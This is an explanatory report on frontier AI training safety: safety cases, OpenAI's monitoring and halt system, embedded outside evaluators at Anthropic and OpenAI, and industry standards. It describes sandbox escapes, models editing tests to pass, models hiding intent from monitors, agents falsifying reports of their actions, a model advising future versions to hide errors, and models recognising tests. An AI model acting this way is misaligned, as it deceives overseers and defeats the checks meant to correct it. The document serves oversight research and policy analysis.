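Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that a safety case has to be "defensible". The burden of proof falls on whoever wants to operate the system. A nuclear operator, for example, has to make a main claim, such as that the cooling system will keep the core from overheating, and divide it into smaller claims about the pumps, the power supply and the staff. It has to support each smaller claim with evidence, such as test results or maintenance records, and can't just report that it has found no faults.

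The operator also has to state its assumptions, because the argument fails if one is false. Suppose the operator assumes that two backup pumps have separate power supplies, and an engineer later connects both to the same cable. Each pump's test results are still accurate, but they no longer show that the plant is safe.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. It counted training as part of development, so the idea of a safety case for a training run predates OpenAI's guidelines.

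For example, a developer might plan a three-week RL run in which a model practises programming tasks. The main claim of its safety case would be that the run will not cause serious harm outside the cluster.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Training will not teach the model to cheat or exceed its task | A review of the tasks and scoring, and the model's behaviour in a smaller run | Somebody adds unreviewed tasks halfway through |
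| If the model tries to leave its sandbox, it will fail | Repeated attempts by other strong models to get out | The network changes, or the model becomes more capable than the ones that tested the sandbox |
| If it does get out, staff will notice and stop it in time | Drills, and replays of earlier incidents | The monitors are off, or nobody knows who should stop the run |

Suppose the developer puts the chance that the model tries to get out of its sandbox at 10%, the chance that the sandbox then fails at 5%, and the chance that staff then fail to stop the model in time at 10%. If the three events are independent, the chance of all three is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. But a model that can get past a good sandbox is probably also better than most at avoiding notice. If staff fail to stop such a model 50% of the time, the overall chance rises to 1 in 400. The developer therefore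 has to show that each safeguard works and that they would not all fail for the same reason.

### What OpenAI expects of a run

OpenAI's guidelines have three parts: technical safeguards, operational guidelines, and investigations of misalignment incidents, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. The technical part covers alignment training, containment and monitoring, much like the three claims in the example.

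RL can teach a model to cheat. If a model alters a programming test to pass it, and the grader (the program or model that scores its attempts) gives it full marks, training makes it more likely to cheat again. OpenAI calls avoiding such rewards the first line of defence, according to The Indian Express. It wants both AI agents and people to review the training data and tasks, and it wants developers to tune their graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment.

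Under the guidelines, automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought. Models often state openly in this reasoning that they plan to cheat. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that when researchers penalised models for such thoughts, most of the misbehaviour continued and the models learned to hide their intent. If the reasoning doesn't affect the score, the model has less reason to disguise it, and a separate monitor can still read it.

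OpenAI also wants developers to track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and to set thresholds above which a training run can't continue. For example, a developer might block a run if the model shows signs of recognising more than a fifth of its tests.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that containment is especially important during training because the model may not yet have completed its safety training. OpenAI wants developers to secure both the sandbox and the research systems that host it. It says they should test these defences repeatedly with checkpoints from frontier runs, because a newer model may escape a sandbox that contained an earlier one. Before each test, they should analyse whether the test itself is safe. They should also test any outside service the model could reach during training. By November, OpenAI was training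 its frontier models without live internet access, and teams of its strongest models were continuously testing the containment.

OpenAI wants live monitoring that catches nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour, even if it raises some false alarms. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the affected run should pause automatically, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). This rule would not have paused the run in September, when a reviewer acknowledged the alert but the run continued. OpenAI therefore also needs its earlier rule that staff must pause the activity unless they can establish that the alert is false.

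Developers should also keep tamper-proof records of what agents do in training, evaluations and internal use, so that investigators can compare what an agent reported with what it did. This matters because METR found that some agents in the July attack had falsified details of their own actions.

### Who can veto a run

Once the training team has written its safety case, someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument, independently assesses the risk and writes a dissent report. The training team must respond to the report. Senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case. Any of them can veto the run, according to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*.

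The veto lets any one reviewer block a training run, so it is a stronger check than the recommendations of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which management can reject. The dissent report should also help, since the senior reviewers would otherwise depend largely on the training team's account.

Still, everyone in this process works for OpenAI, whereas a nuclear operator must normally satisfy an outside regulator. A head of research may also be judging a run they are responsible for. OpenAI wants to hold the leaders in charge of a run accountable for its safety case and the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. This will help only if leaders face worse consequences for approving an unsafe run than for delaying a model.

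thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would ideally give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff as well, so that they are not concentrated at one level of management. Under OpenAI's guidelines, the board's Safety and Security Committee should have access to the safety case, but it is not among the reviewers with a veto.

OpenAI wants a plan for immediately pausing all affected runs if someone discovers a security flaw or another problem that might invalidate the safety case. Auditors should have enough access to check whether the case is valid. Developers should also be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, since it may have generated or graded training data for other models.

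After a serious incident, researchers should look for its cause in training, for instance by repeating part of it without a suspected ingredient. Employees should receive regular updates and be able to request the original records. The company should tell affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings and planned changes when the investigation ends. thezvi would also count an attempt as an incident even when a safeguard stops it or the model gives up for strategic reasons. That seems right, because a failed attempt reveals as much about the model's alignment as a successful one.

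OpenAI was already following these recommendations when it published them, but it was not entirely clear when a safety case had to be ready. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce documentation before "continuing" a frontier RL run, while 卜 describes a requirement that also applies before a run starts. If developers need permission only to continue a run, a model may already have gained dangerous abilities by the time they need it.

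*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI required every research job in which a model acts as an agent to be linked to an approved safety case. For RL runs of this kind, that amounts to a review before training. The guidelines do not cover pretraining.

### Reviews between research and release

The September guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment either. For these, OpenAI relies on its safety reviews between research, internal deployment and external deployment.

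During research, OpenAI is least certain of a model's alignment, so it depends mainly on sandboxing and monitoring. When employees start using the model for practical work, the model has broader access and is harder to keep in a sealed environment, so alignment and controls on the surrounding systems become more important.

Reviewers consider whether the protections together are enough for what the model can do and what it can access. For example, a model might be safe enough to write programs in a sealed environment but not to work with an employee's email and files.

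OpenAI writes that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee. This wording does not require either oversight body to approve every step.

OpenAI says its new requirements slow down releases, and cites GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it held back. That decision is better evidence that OpenAI will act on a bad result than the written procedure is, although it concerned a release rather than the start of a training run.

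### How quickly OpenAI can notice and stop a problem

OpenAI described its expanded monitoring system on 29 October. For most activity, the first layer consists of activation probes, which are programs that use little compute to check the model's internal activity for worrying patterns. OpenAI has not finished assessing whether these probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it also sends a random 5% of the activity they do not flag to the next layer. If the probes completely missed some kind of misbehaviour, a single occurrence would have a 5% chance of reaching the next layer. If the misbehaviour occurred in 45 separate pieces of activity, the chance that at least one would reach that layer is 1 − 0.95<sup>45</sup>, or about 90%.

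Frontier RL runs skip the probes and start with the second layer, an AI reviewer that reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool use, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reads the full record and reconstructs what happened. For sensitive work, another automated system compares the record with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

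This monitoring covers every RL run and every evaluation for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, and most of the work with somewhat weaker models, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds 20% to the computing used for inference (running the model to produce output), though the overhead varies a lot between jobs. If inference made up 80% of the computing in an RL run, monitoring would add about 16% to the total. This is a substantial increase, and a competitor that skipped monitoring could use the same computing for training.

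The main figures for speed come from different kinds of evidence.

| Step or event | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Interval between the AI reviewer's checks on an RL run | No more than 30 minutes | A goal; in October the checks came at the end of each turn and when the agent summarised its earlier work |
| Alert after the system picks up worrying activity | 30 minutes | A target set in August |
| Staff establish whether a top-priority alert is false | 30 minutes | A rule; otherwise they should pause the activity |
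| Model output stops after an order to halt | At most 35 seconds | OpenAI's figure for its own system |
| Alert in the replay of the July attack | About 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox | A simulation by OpenAI |
| Alert in the September incident | Within 15 minutes, with human review starting 3 minutes later | A real event, reported by OpenAI |

If every step took as long as allowed, about 90 minutes could pass between a model's first worrying action and the end of its output. That would have been fast enough in July, because the alert in the replay came more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face, but a quicker attack could finish before anybody intervened.

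The replay shows that the new monitors can recognise the attack that prompted OpenAI to expand them, but it is weaker evidence of how they would handle unfamiliar attacks. Diario TI notes that OpenAI ran the replay itself and that nobody has published an independent validation. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that an outside review found flaws in the monitoring, but that it examined the system as it stood on 21 July, before much of the expansion.

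The September incident is stronger evidence, because the monitors caught an escape that OpenAI had not planned as a test. Business Today reports that a person was looking at the alert within about 18 minutes. But staff took hours to shut the run down, so OpenAI's problem was stopping the run rather than detecting the escape.

On 9 November, OpenAI introduced a central system called Control Room. Each research job receives an identification number, and the software that runs the model must check with Control Room whether that job may continue. Once a person or a monitoring system orders a halt, Control Room refuses further requests from the job. The halt can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the software briefly stores earlier authorisations to cope with the number of requests. OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay. If Control Room becomes unavailable, every request fails, so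 work stops rather than continuing unsupervised.

This is a good design because a halt no longer depends on each research project's code, which changes often. The project's other software may keep running, but it can't get anything more from the model. However, the 35 seconds start only when a person or system gives the order. In September, staff were unsure whether the run should stop, and a faster switch would not have settled that. Control Room would have solved the problem only if the monitoring system had sent the order itself, which the new design allows.

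OpenAI has not released independent test results for Control Room, or figures on how often it has halted jobs, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. Without these, outsiders can't tell how often the system stops real problems or how often false alarms interrupt work. Frequent false alarms could also make the system less safe, because staff who see many of them may become slower to act.

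### When models recognise tests

A safety case for an RL run relies partly on how the model behaved in earlier tests. If the model behaves differently when it detects a test, the results are poor evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

OpenAI acknowledged this problem in 2025, when it worked with Apollo Research on scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned while pursuing another goal. The researchers measured how often models took covert actions, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. They trained models to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) cautions that the models had also become better at recognising evaluations, which may have distorted the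 results. The training may have made the models more honest, or it may partly have taught them to be careful when they recognised a test.

Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model look better than it is. In a more recent study, models that often reasoned about a test's purpose respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* calls this somewhat surprising and suggests that the effect may depend on what the model thinks the test measures. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use.

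Tests can help OpenAI choose the safer of two models, but a safety case has to show that dangerous behaviour is rare enough for the run to go ahead, which is harder. If a model cheats in 1% of tests and its successor in 0.5%, the successor is probably better, but these rates don't establish how often either model would cheat when it believed the task was real.

The problem is growing as models improve, because a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation may be obviously artificial to the next. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A single model can therefore weaken both the evidence for its alignment and the monitoring meant to catch misalignment, so the two safeguards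 can fail together.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra anyway. Either the increase stayed below whatever blocking threshold the company had set, or the threshold applied only to training. thezvi adds that GPT-6 Astra already recognised many tests without mentioning it in its reasoning. A threshold based on what the model writes would miss those cases. It could also encourage developers to make the model stop mentioning tests, which would lower the measured rate without reducing how often the model recognises them.

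OpenAI supplements fixed tests by examining behaviour in real use and by having AI agents try to provoke misbehaviour. It also tracks signs of misalignment throughout an RL run and uses them to decide whether to continue or change the training. This helps catch problems early, but evidence gathered during a run can't support the decision to start it.

### Whether a safety case for a frontier model can be sound

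OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity. A reactor's designers choose how it works, and its physics stays the same during testing. But a training run is meant to change the model, so some of the evidence for its safety is out of date soon after the run begins.

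Writing a real safety case is also messier than the programming run example suggests. In the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic says his team considered nine pathways to harm from a misaligned model. They had to defend a few dozen small claims instead of three large ones, and then wrote a couple of pages on each pathway explaining why the evidence meant the risk was low.

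This method makes each step easier to criticise, but if the list of pathways is incomplete, so is the argument. thezvi has a similar worry about OpenAI's guidelines. He thinks carrying them out in full would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice but would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. OpenAI itself had concluded in July that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

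It is hardest to show that a model is safe when it might be deceiving its developers. In a 2024 sketch, Anthropic imagined developers who could not rule out that their model was able to deliberately underperform in tests or undermine their monitoring. They might have circumstantial evidence that the model was not deceiving them, but that would not give them a simple argument for its safety.

One proposed way to get better evidence is to change how RL works. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) addresses the problem that people may be unable to judge the behaviour of a system much more capable than they are. During training, two such systems would debate the answer to a question, and a person's judgement of the debate would determine their rewards. If this makes honesty the best strategy, training could produce honest systems, and a developer could use that in its safety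 case. It is far from certain that debate would have this effect, and the paper sets out the gaps that researchers still have to close.

Containment is easier to argue for, but a failed escape attempt shows only that the tested model could not escape, and only if it was really trying. OpenAI reduces this problem by testing with new checkpoints, but a model can still improve between tests.

Google DeepMind also tests its Gemini models internally, using automated evaluations and specialist teams that try to get around the models' safeguards, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. These methods can supply evidence for a safety case, but they test a model that already exists. A safety case for an RL run also has to cover the tasks, the cluster and the people who would stop the run.

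## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An outside reader of a safety case cannot tell whether the engineers set up the cluster as the document describes, or whether staff would have stopped the run. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let embedded evaluators examine some of the evidence on company premises. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had offered this on 12 September as part of a wider plan to slow development, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded that day by promising "employee-like access" as well. Both companies accepted outside assessment in the White House accord at the end of the month. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* notes that the accord did not specify how such reviews should work, so the companies and the evaluators had to negotiate the terms.

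### What an evaluator can see that a reader cannot

If a developer publicly reports that its safety committee approved a large RL run, readers can't tell whether the approval came before the run began. An evaluator with an employee's access can look up when the cluster started the job, when each reviewer signed the safety case, and whether anyone edited it later. If the job began on 3 March and the last reviewer signed on 9 March, the model trained for six days without a complete review. If the engineers say the 3 March job was only a small trial, the evaluator can check by comparing the job's size and settings with the safety case and asking the people who launched it.

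METR has already obtained part of this information at Anthropic, where it learned that three unreleased models had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. An evaluator would also need each run's start and approval dates to find out whether a review came before training.

Access can also reveal what a company leaves out of its public conclusions. In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic put the acceleration of its research below a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that a factor above two "seems plausible". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.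 The public wording may have been accurate, but it omitted a doubt about whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold for automated research. An outsider could discover this omission only by reading both versions.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR this kind of access. Reuters reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

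Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. The first two exclusions are easy to justify and should rarely prevent METR from judging whether a model is safe. Architecture is more relevant to that judgment because it affects how much of a model's reasoning appears as text that a monitor can read.

METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices. Anthropic cannot veto the findings, though it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

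Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish all the information relevant to its safety work, because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does and to share reasoned conclusions with the public. It also says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

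METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge in public. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report. After the review, Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

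Starting new evaluators on a small task makes sense because a mistake with sensitive data could do real damage. But an evaluator that hopes to move up a tier has a reason not to annoy the company that decides on promotions.

### OpenAI's four assessments

OpenAI announced its agreements a month later, on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes them as a pilot. The company agreed a separate task with each of four organisations instead of giving one team broad access.

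| Evaluator | Task | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they may interview |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | One run; a broader assessment of monitoring still needs an agreed scope |
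| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests and safety case documents | Six weeks; no published results about models that only OpenAI's staff use |
| Goodfire | Analyse models' internal workings to monitor training and improve alignment | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

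Apollo will assess four claims about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own alignment or control, or that of its successors. As thezvi quotes them, the claims are that training gave models no incentive for subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Outsiders could hardly assess the claim about training without access. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that during training GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes advising its future versions to hide errors from users. Apollo could use the rewards and reasoning from such a run to examine whether the graders had encouraged this behaviour. The claim about internal use is harder to confirm. A single incident would disprove it, but a record with no incidents might only mean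 that the monitors had missed something, so Apollo also needs good evidence that the monitors can detect subversion.

OpenAI may withhold material if providing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how these restrictions affected its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the pilot.

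The rules on conversations are stricter. Apollo can suggest employees to interview, but OpenAI selects them. Evaluators approached by an employee without approval must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for two days. Apollo can publish this if it finds the gap in the logs or if OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses and the logs are outside the agreed scope, Apollo can tell readers only that OpenAI declined to attest and how this limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing hearsay as fact, but it gives OpenAI the most control over information that nobody wrote down, which is what interviews are most valuable for uncovering.

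Transluce, a non-profit, can request more access during its six weeks, and OpenAI will decide whether to grant it. Transluce promises in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* to report which requests OpenAI approved or declined. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive an unredacted copy of Transluce's findings.

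Transluce cannot publish results about internal models, which is a serious restriction. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the July attack on Hugging Face. If Transluce found that the alignment tests had missed a dangerous tendency in a similar model, it could tell the committee but not the public.

None of the four assessments is designed to check whether a run began before its review was complete. Under the published terms, METR will have records of the largest run, while Transluce will have safety case documents. An evaluator would need both sets of documents to compare the dates.

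### Whether the pilot meets Altman's promise

Critics quickly noticed the difference from September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. An ordinary employee could talk to colleagues and read OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work, but none of the four organisations could read it.

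Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, replied that the company was giving deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for assessing safety claims. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

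OpenAI's answer is a reasonable defence of starting small, but it does not show that Altman kept his promise. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. OpenAI said the pilot supports its commitments under the White House accord, which called for much less. thezvi points out that OpenAI did not mention the September promise. He welcomes the choice of evaluators and thinks their work will be valuable, but objects that nobody is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

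Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for setting different terms for each evaluator. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.) The variation alone is not suspicious, because different tasks need different access. The larger problem is that OpenAI makes the final decision on most of the terms.

The pilot may still lead to a better assessment. OpenAI and Transluce plan a further one lasting about eight weeks in early 2027, with more models and with information on how test results influence release decisions.

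### The dispute over who controls publication

Evaluators had to negotiate for the right to publish. In September Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Yet two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over publication.

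Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether the redactions were significant. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed, and its agreement with METR a week later gave Anthropic no veto.

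The companies worried that evaluators would take their secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators from working inside more than one company at a time. The second restriction could have drawbacks, because few people have the necessary skills and an evaluator who knows several companies can compare their practices.

The best evidence of a risk is sometimes also a trade secret, as with the material Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment of the company's research. METR had the right to disclose that its findings depended on missing evidence, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check METR's conclusions.

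Those redactions do not show how Anthropic will treat its embedded evaluators. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended them, said the assessment had begun earlier and was separate from the embedded programme, according to ETV Bharat. UA.News reports that Anthropic may now request removals in three categories: customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Evidence about the causes of faster research could fall outside all three, so a future report on the same subject would be a good test of the new terms.

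### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Evaluators also depend on employees' willingness to talk to them. OpenAI confirmed on 9 October that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation (thezvi, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*), but it did not publish the details.

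The researchers give a different account. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but did not identify anything he had said or done. He added that "talking to METR was my job." He believes the company really dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He denied leaking intellectual property, and the researchers wrote in their letter to OpenAI's oversight groups that he removed sensitive details before sharing material.

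Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. The researchers may have broken a confidentiality rule, and OpenAI may have enforced it more harshly because they were vocal critics. A company can have legal reasons for not publishing the details of a dismissal. But even if OpenAI's decision was justified, its silence means other employees do not know what the three did and so cannot be sure how to avoid doing the same.

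The letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations and to keep its promise to embed evaluators. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations. The approved list in Apollo's agreement provides some clarity, because employees on it know that OpenAI has agreed to the conversation. If an employee who is not on the list takes bad news to Apollo, OpenAI will hear about the approach. California's whistleblower rules may not help, because they do not cover reports to outside evaluators.

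All three researchers have since criticised the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. Balesni wrote that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they were having those conversations at all, given what Altman had promised.

### What evaluators have found so far

The main published findings come from work that evaluators began before the new agreements. These findings are the best available evidence of what outsiders can do with more access than the public has.

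Evaluators have been good at finding technical flaws. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to carry out a similar exercise at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. They found monitoring weaknesses that OpenAI says it has fixed, and a possible way for its Codex programming agents to bypass security restrictions and act with a user's full permissions.

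OpenAI received a 61-page report on that exercise, while the public got a broad summary, according to Channel NewsAsia. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, although they had been able to do so in some earlier work. Apollo's right to describe the effect of redactions is therefore an improvement on OpenAI's terms in the summer.

Evaluators have also criticised companies' reasoning. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about risk. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its model. METR objected to the survey's sample size and wording, and noted that people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

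METR's later assessment of research at Anthropic drew on more kinds of evidence. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal performance data, computing and staffing records, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

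Estimates of the speed-up depend on the method. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, but Lorica notes that other analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR's criticism of the February survey is a good reason to treat that estimate with caution.

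OpenAI's repairs were the clearest changes after these reviews. Cases in which an evaluator's judgement changed a decision about training are harder to find. After METR published its assessment on 5 November, McCandlish promised a report on where Anthropic stood under its own policy. Five days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold for automated research, but it based this on expectations for future models, so METR's findings may not have been the reason for the disclosure.

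### How far the comparison with bank examiners holds

Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent examiners inside the largest banks. Both keep outsiders inside the institution long enough to learn how it works.

American bank examiners and METR differ most in their powers. Bank examiners have a legal right to a bank's records, and their agency can order the bank to change its practices. METR has access only because Anthropic agreed to provide it, and it cannot order Anthropic to do anything. If METR found that a run had started without a complete review, it could publish the finding, but Anthropic could continue the run.

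A bank also cannot choose its examiners, because the supervising agency assigns them. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators, and OpenAI must approve the individual Transluce staff who take part. A company has legitimate reasons to screen people for security risks and conflicts of interest, but it could use the same power to keep out a critic, and outsiders would struggle to tell which it had done.

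Money is a smaller problem than it might seem. Banks pay for their own supervision through compulsory fees, which works because they cannot switch to a more lenient examiner. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. METR used $400,000 in computing credits to investigate the Hugging Face attack, less than 1% of the about $71 million in funding commitments it raised in the six months to August 2026.

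Goodfire's position is less clear. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work. Goodfire mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, which may well make models safer but is not an independent check like a bank examiner's.

Companies have more influence over evaluators through access than through money, because an evaluator that loses its access cannot do its work, however much money it has. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

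METR's team is also small. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag, argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and to leave some things unreviewed. This is a strong objection to treating METR's silence about a subject as reassurance, but a weaker one to an investigation of a single question. Six people can compare the start dates of a few large runs with the dates of those runs' reviews.

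METR has one advantage over bank examiners, which is that it can publish its findings. Examiners' reports on individual banks are normally confidential, but the supervising agency can still act on them. METR has no legal powers and depends on publicity, so restrictions on publication would weaken it far more than they weaken a bank examiner.

### Proposed standards for evaluators and audits

Evaluators have tried to agree on conditions so that none has to bargain alone. In September they published a letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access to laboratories and protection from retaliation. According to Reuters, more than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI methods.

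METR proposed more specific conditions on 14 October. It said developers should allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and let evaluators be open about redactions and limits on their access. Mother Jones quotes METR as saying that, for experiments on unreleased models, it would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including the training code, as an employee studying similar questions.

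Anthropic's agreement comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, although it excludes model architecture, a limit that some employees would not face. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo meets the condition on openness about limits much better than the condition on private interviews. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. METR wanted a broad survey of misalignment, including incidents inside the company, but OpenAI agreed to an assessment of one run, within which METR can set its own priorities.

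The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard for evaluators' minimum operating conditions. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot. If other evaluators do the same, readers will be able to compare what each company allowed, which is difficult when every agreement has its own terms.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes grading audits on four "AI Assurance Levels", which range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification that could withstand deliberate deception by the company. OpenAI's pilots are time-limited and depend heavily on material that OpenAI selects. METR's work at Anthropic has a broader scope but still relies on records that Anthropic keeps. To rule out a hidden training run, METR would need evidence that Anthropic does not control.

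## The Frontier Model Forum and the planned standards body for frontier AI

Evaluators negotiate with each company separately, so what counts as an adequate check differs between developers. An industry body could set the same rules for all of them. The leading developers set up a joint organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023 but gave it no power over its members. In September 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning another body with a larger role.

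### What the Forum does

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, a few days after making their commitments to the White House. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum is a non-profit funded by its members' fees. It promotes safety research, collects good practices and explains them to governments. Together with several philanthropic donors, it also set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside research.

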